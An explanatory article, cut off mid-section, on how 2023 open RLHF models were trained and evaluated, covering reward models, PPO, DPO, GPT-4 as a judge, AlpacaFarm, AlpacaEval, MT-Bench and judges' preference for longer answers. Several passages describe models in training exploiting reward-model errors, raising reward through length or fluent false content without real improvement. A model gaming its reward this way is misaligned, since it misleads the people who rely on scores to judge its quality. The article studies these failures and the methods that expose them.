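# GPT-4 judges, answer length and the evaluation of open RLHF models in 2023

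## What is RLHF, and what were academic groups trying to reproduce in 2023?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write answers that people prefer. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to write answers that the second model scores highly. Researchers first used RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games, and later to summarise text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to a broad range of written instructions at OpenAI and called the resulting models InstructGPT. ChatGPT followed in November 2022, and through 2023 academic groups tried to get comparable results with models, data and code that anyone could inspect.

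The groups then had to find out whether they had succeeded. Paying people to compare answers is slow and expensive, so many groups used GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, to pick the better of two answers. GPT-4 often picked the longer one. Because RLHF also tended to make answers longer, a higher score could mean that the model had improved or only that it had become wordier.

### One prompt through the pipeline

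*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) included the prompt "I'm trying to teach myself to have nicer handwriting. Can you help?" in a test set for models of this sort. A model fresh from pretraining has only learned to continue the kind of text found on the internet, so it may well continue this prompt with more questions from the same imaginary forum user.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) deals with that. People write good answers to the handwriting question and thousands of other prompts, and the model is trained to copy them. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts at this stage. The resulting SFT model is written $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)$, the probability it assigns to answer $y$ given prompt $x$.

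The next step is to collect preference pairs. The SFT model samples its words with some randomness, so it can produce several different answers to the same prompt. Suppose one is "Slow down, and practise the letters you find hardest for ten minutes a day", and another is "Handwriting is a skill that many people would like to improve." A human labeller picks the first, which gives useful advice. OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine answers for each of some 33,000 prompts, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The training data records the prompt, the winner and the loser for each pair, but not the labeller's reason, so we cannot tell from the data whether accuracy, tone or length decided the choice.

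Labellers also disagree with one another. The contractors who labelled OpenAI's training data agreed about 73% of the time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) found only about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers.

The reward model turns these choices into a single number for any answer, $R(x, y)$. It is usually a copy of the SFT model with its final layer replaced, so that it puts out a score where it used to put out words. The scores connect to the choices through the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

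$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left[R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_2)\right]}}$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$, which depends only on the gap between the two scores. If the practical advice scores 1.2 and the platitude 0.2, the gap is 1 and the formula gives about 0.73, so about 73 labellers in 100 should choose the advice. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability of each choice. If the labeller chose the advice, this loss is 0.31. If the two scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.31, and the next update would raise the advice's score and lower the platitude's.

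A reward model predicts human preferences imperfectly. The one trained by Ouyang and colleagues predicted about 70% of the preferences of labellers whose choices it had never seen, compared with 72% for the labellers it had trained on.

The last step is reinforcement learning, most often with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). The language model starts as a copy of the SFT model, writes fresh answers to a new batch of prompts, and receives a score from the reward model for each. PPO then shifts the model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. No person looks at these answers. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, write the quantity that PPO maximises as

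$$R(x,y) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(y \mid x)\;\|\;\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the model in training. The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the model has moved from the SFT model, and $\lambda$ sets the price of moving. In practice the penalty on a sampled answer is $\lambda$ times the logarithm of how much more probable that answer has become. Say that PPO has made some reply to the handwriting prompt 22,000 times as probable as it was under the SFT model. The logarithm of 22,000 is about 10. At $\lambda = 0.04$, the standard setting in Singhal and colleagues' experiments, the penalty comes to 0.4, and an answer that gains a full point of reward is still worth the move. At $\lambda = 0.12$ the penalty is 1.2 and the move costs more than it earns.

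According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty keeps the model near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and stops the model from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. OpenAI set the penalty's coefficient at 0.02, while Anthropic used 0.001 and suspected that it could drop the penalty altogether. The two coefficients are only loosely comparable because the labs' reward scales may differ.

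Length can influence training through $R$, even though the objective has no length term. If the winning answers in the preference pairs tended to be longer than the losing ones, a reward model can learn to favor length along with whatever else made them win, and PPO will then push the model being trained toward longer answers.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in May 2023, trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It raises the probability of each winning answer relative to the losing one, measuring both against their probabilities under the SFT model. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, DPO has the same optimum as the KL-penalised objective above.

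### What the labs had made public

A fair amount of the information needed to copy this pipeline was public by early 2023. Ouyang and colleagues described all the steps, the sizes of the datasets, the loss functions and many of the training settings. They also printed a long excerpt from their labelling instructions for the final evaluations, with a link to the full text. In the excerpt, they asked for answers that are not "overly long or rambling". Bai and colleagues at Anthropic went further on data by releasing the helpfulness comparisons that their crowdworkers had made.

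OpenAI did not publish its comparisons, many of them on prompts from its customers, or its models. It also published no comparably detailed paper on ChatGPT. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), an announcement from a group of mostly Californian university researchers, said that ChatGPT's training and architecture details "remain unclear".

Like other outsiders, Dubois and colleagues could not be sure which parts of OpenAI's method mattered. Researchers had recently learned that only one model in OpenAI's instruct series, text-davinci-003, had been trained with reinforcement learning using PPO. Its predecessor, text-davinci-002, worked very well without it, so some researchers concluded that reinforcement learning might not matter much. An academic group could therefore follow the published method faithfully, get a disappointing model, and be unable to tell whether the fault lay in its data, its settings,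 its smaller base model or the method itself.

### Copying a strong model, or learning from preferences

Two quite different kinds of project went by the name of open ChatGPT alternatives that spring, and people often ran them together.

The better-known projects did no RLHF. At Stanford, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) built *Alpaca* by fine-tuning LLaMA 7B, a base model that Meta had just released to researchers, on 52,000 instructions with answers written by text-davinci-003. The project cost less than $600. Two and a half weeks later, LMSYS released Vicuna, a LLaMA model fine-tuned on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared on a website. Both projects did only the SFT step, using a stronger model's answers in place of human-written ones. Neither group collected preference pairs or trained a reward model.

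Copying text-davinci-003 passes on some effects of RLHF, because that model had been trained with PPO. Copying also passes on answer length. Taori and colleagues noticed that Alpaca's answers were typically shorter than ChatGPT's, and attributed this to text-davinci-003's short answers. LMSYS described Vicuna's answers as more detailed and better structured than Alpaca's. Two models with the same base and the same type of training could therefore differ in answer length just because the models they copied did.

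Other projects did learn from preferences. In his lecture *Aligning open language models*, Lambert calls StableVicuna, released in late April 2023, the first open RLHF model. Unlike Vicuna, it was trained with PPO, partly on Anthropic's public comparisons. A few weeks later Dubois and colleagues trained PPO models from LLaMA, using pairwise judgements from paid workers in one version and from language models imitating such workers in another. DPO then made preference training much easier to run, but no DPO model attracted wide attention until Zephyr β in the autumn. It was a fine-tune of the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral 7B. Tulu 2, from Lambert's institute, the Allen Institute for AI, scaled DPO to 70 billion parameters.

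An open reproduction is an attempt outside the frontier labs, with published methods or weights, to obtain the results of their RLHF training. Alpaca and Vicuna sought those results without RLHF, by imitating the outputs of OpenAI models. A high score for either was evidence that imitation takes few resources, but it had no bearing on whether anyone outside the labs could make RLHF work. The relevant comparison for a preference-trained model is with its own SFT starting point, because that isolates the effect of preference training.

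### A result without an answer key

Some failures are easy to mark, such as when Alpaca named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania instead of Dodoma. The handwriting question has no single correct answer, and neither do most of the prompts that people give a chatbot. Dubois and colleagues' test set also contains a request to turn Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech into a rap song, for which hundreds of different replies would be acceptable. After RLHF, a group can therefore report that a human or automated judge prefers the new model's answers to another model's.

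Results are usually reported as a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers a model's answer to that of a fixed comparison model. The win rate depends on the prompts, the comparison model and the judge. In Alpaca's first test, five student authors compared its answers blind with those of text-davinci-003, and Alpaca won 90 comparisons to 89, a win rate of just over 50%. Even with blind judging, 179 comparisons by five of the model's own developers are thin evidence, and Taori and colleagues acknowledged that their test was limited in scale and diversity.

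An automatic judge is a language model, in 2023 usually GPT-4, that a researcher prompts to score answers or to choose the better of two. It makes win rates inexpensive to measure, but its judgments favor some qualities over others, partly because of the prompt. For example, LMSYS asked GPT-4 to rate answers on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail, and more detailed answers tend to be longer.

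A length preference is a judge's tendency to choose the longer answer, whatever the reason. Length bias is the part of that preference that the quality of the longer answer does not justify. The handwriting prompt shows the difference. Start from the 14-word answer above, and consider two invented ways of making it longer:

- "Slow down, and practise the letters you find hardest for ten minutes a day. Write on lined paper, copy from a printed alphabet, and keep last week's page beside you to see which letters still lean."
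- "Nicer handwriting is a great goal, and many people share it. Slow down, and practise the letters you find hardest for ten minutes a day. With regular practice, your handwriting will get much nicer over time."

Both are 36 words long. The version with lined paper and a printed alphabet gives the learner three more things to do, so a judge has good reason to prefer it to the short answer. The version about great goals adds nothing the learner could use. A judge who prefers that one to the short answer is showing length bias, or perhaps a liking for encouragement, which is hard to tell apart from length bias. In a table of win rates, both choices appear as one win for the longer answer.

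A finding that a judge picks the longer answer in, say, 70% of pairs does not settle much by itself, because some of those answers may deserve to win. Separating the deserved wins from the undeserved ones takes an independent measure of quality, and researchers used the judge because they lacked one. Singhal and colleagues allow that length may be legitimate to optimise, since longer answers can be more informative, but they worry that PPO may be raising its score through length without improving other qualities.

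Reward models can go wrong in the same direction. Bai and colleagues tested theirs on hand-written pairs of answers and highlighted the worst failure, on a question about how US presidential elections work. In the better answer, the assistant admits it doesn't know and suggests a web search. The worse answer runs to several confident paragraphs and gets the numbers wrong, including the total number of electors, which it gives as 270 instead of 538. The reward models scored the long, wrong answer much higher. Length was not the only difference, since the wrong answer was also fluent and looked helpful. Anthropic's staff had also written it, so it was unlike the model-written text on which the reward models had trained. But PPO optimises against this kind of scorer, and Bai and colleagues warn that the model in training may exploit any such weakness to increase its reward without improving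 in people's judgment.

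## How did GPT-4 win rates become the usual test of open models?

GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and that month LMSYS used it to grade chatbots in the announcement of Vicuna. By the end of June, two public benchmarks, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, also used GPT-4 as a judge. Lambert counts both among the four most popular evaluations of aligned models over the following year. Between March and June, two groups compared GPT-4's choices with those of paid human raters and reached rather different levels of confidence in GPT-4 as a judge.

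### Vicuna's 90%

LMSYS found that chatbots answered the test questions used for Alpaca so well that people could hardly tell their answers apart. The team therefore chose eight categories of question, including roleplay, coding and Fermi problems (rough estimates of unknown quantities), and prompted GPT-4 to write ten questions for each. They collected answers to the 80 questions from Vicuna 13B, LLaMA, Alpaca, Bard and ChatGPT. For each question, they put Vicuna's answer and one other model's into a single prompt and had GPT-4 score each out of ten and explain the scores.

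Vicuna scored a total of 638 points over the 80 questions and ChatGPT scored 693. The ratio of these totals, 92%, is the source of the "90%* ChatGPT Quality" in the announcement's title. In a footnote to the asterisk, LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". It also noted that GPT-4 was not very good at judging coding and maths answers.

The ratio of total scores makes the gap between Vicuna and ChatGPT look smaller than it was. By the same calculation, the LLaMA base model reached 74% of Vicuna's total, although GPT-4 preferred Vicuna's answer on more than 90% of the questions. Even a model that barely answers questions gets several points out of ten, so its percentage is well above zero. Vicuna's total also depended on which model it was compared with. Its answers earned 704 points next to Alpaca's and 638 next to ChatGPT's, a difference of about 0.8 points per question. Per-question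 preferences are easier to interpret. GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer as equal to or better than ChatGPT's on 45% of the questions and preferred ChatGPT's on the other 55%.

Projects that adopted the method repeated few of these qualifications. In June 2023, LMSYS reported in *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* that the method had become popular and that several other projects had adopted it.

### Guanaco, and a first check against people

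One of those projects was QLoRA, a way of fine-tuning large models with less memory by storing the base model's weights in 4 bits and training only a small set of added weights. In *QLoRA*, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) used it to fine-tune LLaMA models of four sizes on conversations that volunteers had written for the Open Assistant project, and called the results Guanaco. They did only supervised fine-tuning, although the dataset included human rankings that would have allowed RLHF.

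Dettmers and colleagues first used Vicuna's 80 questions and scoring method, in which GPT-4 scored each model's answer and ChatGPT's out of ten. GPT-4 gave higher marks to whichever answer came first in the prompt, so they ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results. Guanaco 65B got 96.7% of ChatGPT's score in one order and 101.9% in the other, a mean of 99.3%. The 95% confidence interval was plus or minus 4.4 points, and many models' intervals overlapped. They suspected that the ten-point scale caused some of this uncertainty, since it was unclear what an 8 meant from one question to the next.

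They therefore recommended direct comparisons. GPT-4 picked the better of two answers, or declared a tie, for every pair of systems, on the 80 Vicuna questions and on 953 user messages from Open Assistant's validation data. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, did the same job on the 80 questions, three workers to a pair. The group converted all these choices into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which the expected share of wins for model A over model B is

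$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

The Elo formula is the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale. Two models with equal ratings are expected to win equally often, and a model with a 100-point lead is expected to win about 64% of the time.

Human judges and GPT-4 both ranked GPT-4 first and Guanaco 65B second, but the gap was wider when GPT-4 was the judge. The human ratings were 1176 for GPT-4 and 1023 for Guanaco 65B, which gives Guanaco 65B about a 30% chance of beating GPT-4 on a given question. With GPT-4 as judge, the ratings were 1348 and 1022, and the chance falls to about 13%. Dettmers and colleagues read this as a sign that GPT-4 favors its own answers.

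Human raters and GPT-4 disagreed most about the smallest model, Guanaco 7B. The human raters ranked it third of eight systems and ChatGPT seventh, while GPT-4 ranked Guanaco 7B last. Without Guanaco 7B, the two rankings differ only in the order of ChatGPT and Guanaco 13B. GPT-4's rankings also varied with the questions used. It ranked ChatGPT fifth on the 80 Vicuna questions and second on the 953 Open Assistant messages.

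Dettmers and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of 0.55 between people's rankings and GPT-4's, where 1 means the rankings are identical. For single questions they used Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.25 between GPT-4 and the human majority, and 0.42 among the human raters. People agreed less when comparing two strong systems, and the researchers also disagreed with one another when they compared ChatGPT's answers with Guanaco 65B's by hand.

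They concluded that GPT-4 was a "somewhat reliable alternative" to human evaluation. That is a fair summary of these numbers, but it fits poorly with their claim that Guanaco could rival ChatGPT, which depended on gaps of a few points in such evaluations. They also published some of Guanaco's mistakes. When asked to factorise 1833, which is 3 × 13 × 47, the 65B model said the number was prime and then gave an incorrect factorisation.

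### AlpacaFarm's simulated raters

AlpacaFarm, released the same month, was the most thorough attempt of the year to show that language models could stand in for human raters. Dubois and colleagues wanted to make RLHF research cheap enough to repeat. Training methods would be developed and compared using simulated raters, which both supplied the preference pairs for training the reward model and judged the finished models. Researchers would pay for human data only at the end.

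Dubois and colleagues first gave GPT-4 a single prompt with guidelines and a few examples. It agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, but its judgments were too consistent. When the group compared one judgment of a pair of answers with the majority of other judgments from the same source, the two differed 35% of the time for human raters and only 10% of the time for the single GPT-4 prompt.

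The consistency mattered when a model was trained heavily against a reward model. With human preferences, the model's win rate rose with its reward for a while, then fell because the model had begun to exploit the reward model's errors, which researchers call over-optimization. With the single GPT-4 prompt, the win rate kept rising, so a researcher relying on it would have concluded that training could go on much longer than it should.

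To imitate a crowd of people more closely, the group built 13 simulated annotators. Five ran on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on text-davinci-003. They differed in prompt wording, output format, the number of worked examples and the number of pairs they judged at once. The group told one GPT-4 annotator to prefer long answers and another to prefer short ones. It also randomized the order of the two answers in each pair, because the models tended to favor the first.

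The group added further noise to the training data by flipping 25% of the choices. In practice, it replaced half of the labels with coin tosses, half of which come out wrong on average, so it paid for only half as many model judgments. Of the flip rates tested, 25% was the lowest that reproduced the rise and fall seen with human data.

The judge used for evaluation had no flips, since they would not have changed any ranking. If a model truly wins a share $w$ of its comparisons, random flipping at 25% turns that into

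$$w' = 0.75\,w + 0.25\,(1 - w) = 0.25 + 0.5\,w$$

Noise would move two models with win rates of 40% and 60% to 45% and 55%. It would halve the gap between them without changing their order, so it would only make real differences harder to see.

The test set had 805 instructions from five public sources: 252 from the test set of Self-Instruct, an earlier project on generating instructions, 188 from Open Assistant, 156 from Koala (a Berkeley chatbot), 129 from Anthropic's helpfulness data and the 80 Vicuna questions. Dubois and colleagues could not release the instructions people had typed into the public Alpaca demo, for privacy reasons, so they chose a mixture that resembled them. Each system's score was its win rate against text-davinci-003. Across 11 systems, win rates on the 805 instructions closely tracked those on 200 real demo instructions ($r^2 = 0.97$).

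### How well the simulation matched people

The human ratings came from Mechanical Turk. The group tested 34 workers, kept the 16 who agreed with the researchers' own choices more than 70% of the time, and paid a median of $21 an hour. During the project it also dropped one worker who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time. That worker may have been guessing, but the decision meant that GPT-4 helped determine whose ratings the group used to check its simulated raters, all of which ran on OpenAI models.

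On individual pairs, the 13 simulated annotators agreed with the majority of three human raters 65% of the time, almost as often as a fourth crowdworker did (66%). Both rates are modest, since random guessing would agree 50% of the time.

The second check compared whole systems. The group ran each training method twice, once with simulated preferences and a simulated judge and once with human preferences and human judges, then compared the two rankings. The Spearman correlation was 0.98. According to a figure caption, it falls to 0.94 without the models the group had not trained itself, such as GPT-4 and the LLaMA base model.

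Both correlations can be reproduced from the published win rates, and both rest on little data. The 0.98 comes from ranking ten systems, with two pairs of neighbours swapped, and the 0.94 comes from ranking six, with one pair swapped. The set of ten includes the LLaMA base model, which won 7% of its comparisons when humans judged, and GPT-4, which won 70%. Any sensible judge would put those two at opposite ends. Dettmers and colleagues got a much lower correlation from mostly good chatbots, which are harder to rank.

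Preference training produced similar gains in both versions. The SFT starting point, LLaMA 7B fine-tuned on 10,000 examples, had a win rate of 36.7% with the simulated judge and 44.3% with the human raters. PPO raised these to 46.8% and 55.1%, gains of about 10 and 11 points. Each figure has a standard error below two points, so chance does not explain the gains.

PPO did better than every other method the group tested with human judges. Best-of-$n$ sampling came second. In this method, the SFT model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest, so the language model needs no further training. With $n = 1024$, best-of-$n$ had a 50.7% win rate with human judges. DPO matched PPO in simulation, but the group did not test it with human judges. The simulator did less well in a further check, in which human raters judged PPO models trained only on simulated preferences.

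### Longer answers, and a small model above ChatGPT

The answers also got longer. The SFT model's answers averaged 278 characters. Choosing the best of 16 answers raised the average to 570, and PPO raised it to 637. The main text gives the PPO figure in "tokens", but the appendix lists 637.7 characters for a PPO model, and the models had a limit of 300 tokens. The PPO models trained on human preferences averaged between 496 and 683 characters, depending on how long they were trained.

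In the paper's examples, some of the extra text was false. Asked "Who made Berlin?", the SFT model replied in one sentence that the German people had. The PPO model trained on human preferences wrote a paragraph on the city's history that called Otto von Bismarck its mayor. The version trained on simulated preferences credited two tribes called Tubal and Jabal, and then the Romans, who it said renamed the city Berlinium. A hurried reader could easily mistake either paragraph for the better answer. Dubois and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether their training had improved faithfulness or knowledge.

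Human raters preferred the longer of two answers 62% of the time, and simulated annotators did so 64% of the time. When only one answer contained a list, human raters chose it 69% of the time and simulated annotators 63%.

The strangest result was that human raters scored the PPO model, a 7-billion-parameter academic model, about as highly as ChatGPT, the product it was meant to imitate. They preferred the PPO model's answers to text-davinci-003's 55.1% of the time and ChatGPT's answers to text-davinci-003's 52.9% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. The simulated judge put ChatGPT well ahead, at 61.4% to the PPO model's 46.8%.

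Dubois and colleagues thought the likely cause was a length limit they had imposed on ChatGPT. Without a limit, ChatGPT wrote much longer answers than their own models, so they had told it to stay under 1,000 characters. Its answers then averaged 333 characters, about half the length of the PPO model's. The researchers pointed out that on AlpacaEval, where ChatGPT had no limit, it won 89% of its comparisons and the PPO model won 44%.

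Length may well be the main reason, though the evidence does not isolate it. AlpacaEval also used a different judge and longer answers from text-davinci-003. Mechanical Turk workers in the Guanaco study had also rated a 7B model above ChatGPT, and the description of that evaluation mentions no length limit on ChatGPT's answers. Crowdworkers may not be very good at telling a strong chatbot from a weak but fluent one on everyday questions. The two explanations are compatible, since raters who cannot tell which answer is more accurate have to judge by something else, such as length.

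### Agreement on a shared preference

A judge could pass these tests and still have a misleading preference for longer answers, because the tests compared the simulated raters with people, who shared that preference. In the extreme case, two raters who always picked the longer answer would agree on every pair and rank any set of models identically, giving a perfect correlation, without considering whether any answer was right.

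Real raters are less extreme, but the arithmetic works in a similar way. A rater's choice on one question depends partly on quality, partly on features such as length, and partly on what amounts to chance. Over 805 questions the chance part largely cancels out, so single judgments can match the human majority only 65% of the time while the rankings of whole systems match almost perfectly. A preference for length that both judges share does not cancel out, because it favors the longer answer on every question.

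Agreement with human raters on single pairs doesn't help much either, because a rule that looks only at length scores almost as well as a person. When the Stanford group later tested judges for AlpacaEval, they included a rule that always chooses the longer answer. It matched the majority of human raters 62.2% of the time, while one human matched the majority of the others 65.7% of the time.

The human ranking of the systems that Dubois and colleagues trained also roughly follows answer length. The top three methods were PPO, best-of-$n$ and expert iteration (fine-tuning on the best-of-$n$ answers), and nearly all of their versions averaged more than 450 characters. The bottom three averaged between 278 and 383. A judge who preferred long answers would have reproduced most of this ranking, and so would a judge who recognized real improvements, if those improvements came with length.

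Length alone cannot explain the human raters' choices, though. The untuned LLaMA model wrote the longest answers, averaging 950 characters, and won the fewest comparisons. GPT-4 won the most, with answers averaging about 500. Among the three weakest trained models, the one with the shortest answers did best. The experiment did not compare answers of equal length, so it does not show how much other qualities mattered.

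Dubois and colleagues were building a simulator of crowdworkers, so it suited their purpose that the simulator shared the crowdworkers' preference for longer outputs. They listed the crowdworkers' preference among the limitations of their validation. Treating the resulting win rate as a measure of quality is a problem, because the validation had only shown that it predicted what crowdworkers would choose.

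### AlpacaEval and MT-Bench

In June the same group turned the evaluation half of AlpacaFarm into a public leaderboard, AlpacaEval. It kept the 805 instructions and still compared models with text-davinci-003, but used longer answers from that model. It replaced the pool of 13 annotators with one GPT-4 prompt, which shows the two answers in random order and asks for a ranking. The score is still the win rate, with identical answers counted as half a win. The group adapted the prompt from an earlier project and changed it to reduce the preference for longer outputs. With this prompt, GPT-4 agreed with the human majority 69.2% of the time, more often than a single human did.

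On an early version of the leaderboard, ChatGPT had a win rate of 86.1%, Guanaco 65B 71.8%, Vicuna 13B 70.4% and Alpaca 7B 26.5%. AlpacaFarm's PPO model trained on human feedback had 41.2%, well below the 55.1% it had received from human raters against shorter text-davinci-003 answers. With Claude as the judge instead of GPT-4, its win rate rose to 46.5%, and with ChatGPT it rose to 60.2%, so the same answers beat text-davinci-003 only when ChatGPT was the judge.

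AlpacaEval's developers advised against using it for important decisions such as whether to release a model, and its leaderboard carried a caution that GPT-4 may favor longer outputs and models fine-tuned on GPT-4 outputs. GPT-4 started at 95.3%, which left little room for higher scores. In September, Lambert notes, it was overtaken by an open model called XwinLM 70B, whose developers claimed to have used RLHF but published no paper or details. AlpacaEval 2.0 replaced text-davinci-003 with GPT-4 Turbo as the baseline model, and later versions also corrected for length.

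MT-Bench came from LMSYS, which had started the use of GPT-4 as a judge of open models with Vicuna, and it fixed several weaknesses of that first test. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wrote 80 new questions by hand, ten in each of eight categories. Each question has a follow-up. For example, a model writes a travel post about Hawaii and then has to rewrite it with every sentence starting with the letter A.

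GPT-4 scores each turn of one model's answers out of ten, without comparing them with another model's, and the benchmark score is the average. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 judged answers to maths and reasoning questions much better with a reference answer in the prompt. Grading one answer at a time avoids the problem that the order of two answers can change GPT-4's verdict. When the group showed GPT-4 two similar answers and then swapped them, its verdict stayed the same only 65% of the time.

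"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" checked GPT-4's judgments against about 3,000 votes by 58 people, mostly graduate students, on the answers of six models. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with these experts 85% of the time and the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time, which are the figures usually quoted. With ties counted, agreement was 66% for GPT-4 and 63% among the experts, compared with 33% for random choice among the three options. The six models ranged from untuned LLaMA 13B to GPT-4. Agreement was about 70% when two models were close and nearly 100% when they were far apart, so the average depends heavily on how many easy pairs were included. The 85% therefore does not mean that GPT-4 had become a much better judge than the 65% in AlpacaFarm suggested. The paper also tested judges for a bias towards wordy answers.

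The open models looked weaker on the new questions. Vicuna 13B scored 6.39 and Guanaco 65B scored 6.41, while ChatGPT scored 7.94. Both open models got about 81% of ChatGPT's score, down from 92% and 99% on the old questions. This ratio is no more meaningful than it was in March, but it was the original measure, so the drop shows how much the earlier headlines depended on easy questions.

In the same paper, Zheng and colleagues trained one version of Vicuna 7B on just 3,000 selected conversations and another on the full dataset, which had more than 70 times as much text. GPT-4 gave the two versions nearly equal scores, 5.95 and 6.00, but on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, they scored 37.3% and 47.1%. Zheng and colleagues concluded that a small dataset can quickly teach a style that GPT-4 rates highly, without adding much knowledge.

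| Test (2023) | Prompts | Comparison model | Judge and score | Vicuna 13B | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna announcement, March | 80, written by GPT-4 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 scores both answers out of ten; total as a share of ChatGPT's | 92% | 100% by definition |
| Guanaco evaluation, May | The same 80; 953 more for direct comparisons | ChatGPT; all other systems in direct comparisons | As for Vicuna, averaged over both orders; Elo from GPT-4's and human choices | 94.9% | 100% by definition |
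| AlpacaFarm, May | 805 | text-davinci-003 | 13 simulated annotators; win rate | not listed | 61.4% |
| AlpacaEval, June | 805 | text-davinci-003, longer answers | One GPT-4 prompt; win rate | 70.4% | 86.1% |
| MT-Bench, June | 80, each with a follow-up | none | GPT-4 scores each turn out of ten; average | 6.39 | 7.94 |

### What a human evaluation cost

The standard reason for using GPT-4 was that human evaluation cost too much. Zheng and colleagues called it "exceptionally slow and costly". AlpacaFarm reported that 1,000 comparisons cost about $300 with crowdworkers and $12 with its simulated judge, so evaluating one model on all 805 instructions cost $242 with crowdworkers and about $10 with the judge. Lambert later estimated that the price per model had fallen to about $5 for AlpacaEval and 50 cents for MT-Bench.

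Those are large ratios, but $242 is not a large sum for a university group. LMSYS spent about $300 on training Vicuna 13B, and Alpaca cost up to $600. A team that could pay for either could have paid for one human evaluation of the finished model. Dettmers et al. and Dubois et al. hired raters on Mechanical Turk, which made their papers more informative.

Cost is a much better reason to use automatic judges while developing a model than for testing the final one. A group trying out 100 combinations of settings would pay about $24,000 for human comparisons and $1,000 for simulated ones. The AlpacaEval developers estimated that 1,000 comparisons took about ten hours of human work, not counting the time to find and screen raters, or about 24 minutes with GPT-4. Another group can also rerun an automatic judge on the same answers, but it can't bring back the same crowd of human raters.

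The $242 also paid for only one opinion per instruction, which gives the win rate a standard error of nearly two percentage points. That is small enough to confirm an 11-point gain from PPO but too large to separate models two or three points apart. Halving the error takes four times as many judgments, or nearly $1,000. Better raters also cost more. The graduate students who judged MT-Bench got $20 for 20 questions, over three times the crowdworkers' price.

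So academics could generally have afforded human raters for a paper's main claim, but they could not have bought fast, repeated human evaluations. A human check might not have helped much with length, though, because the crowdworkers available at that price chose the longer answer almost as often as the simulated judge did.

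## Do automatic judges reward length itself or what longer answers contain?

A judge that usually picks the longer answer may be biased toward length, or the longer answers may be better. Collecting more verdicts does not settle which, because longer chatbot answers ordinarily also contain more. Researchers therefore need pairs in which the longer answer does not contain more, or an outside opinion on which answer is better.

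### How to separate length from content

The most direct test is to pad an answer, lengthening it without adding anything useful, and have the judge compare the two versions. A fair judge should call a tie or prefer the original. The 36-word handwriting answer that opened by praising the learner's goal is padded this way.

Truncation reverses the padding test by cutting a complete answer short, so that the longer version is better. A judge with a strong length bias passes easily, so truncation alone can't reveal that bias. It is useful for checking judges that reject padding, since some of them might simply favor short answers.

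| Kind of judge | Choice between an answer and its padded version | Choice between a complete answer and its truncated version |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards length only | Padded | Complete |
| Rewards useful content | Tie, or the original | Complete |
| Prefers short answers | Original | Truncated |
| Cannot tell the difference | No pattern | No pattern |

Researchers can compare a judge's choices with human choices without rewriting any answers. They give the judge and a person the same pairs of answers, then look at the pairs in which the person chose the shorter one. If the judge keeps choosing the longer answer in those pairs, it has a stronger length preference than people do. This method doesn't detect a bias that people and the judge share.

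None of these designs isolates length perfectly. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) notes that padding may also change an answer's fluency or style. Researchers can avoid rewriting by sampling several answers to one prompt, but they then struggle to ensure that the long and short ones are equally good.

### The repetitive list

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng and colleagues tested judges with padded lists. They took 23 model answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and put the reworded list in front of the original. A five-item list became a ten-item list that made every point twice. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer to the original.

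Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of 23 answers (91.3%), and GPT-4 failed on 2 of 23 (8.7%). The judges always rated two identical answers as a tie, so the added text caused their failures.

GPT-4 was clearly better than the other two, but 23 answers give only a rough estimate of its failure rate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 28%. The test is also narrow, because a judge can notice that a list makes each point twice and still overvalue ordinary wordiness. AlpacaFarm's PPO models lengthened their answers about Berlin with new statements, some of them false, and a judge that checks only for repetition would not penalize those.

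### GPT-4's choices beside people's

Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on less artificial material in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*. They sampled 100 answers from Vicuna 7B to each of three MT-Bench prompts: a travel post about Hawaii, an email to a professor about a paper, and a blog post comparing smartphones. GPT-4 compared pairs of answers to the same prompt in both orders, and they counted a pair as a draw unless GPT-4 chose the same answer both times.

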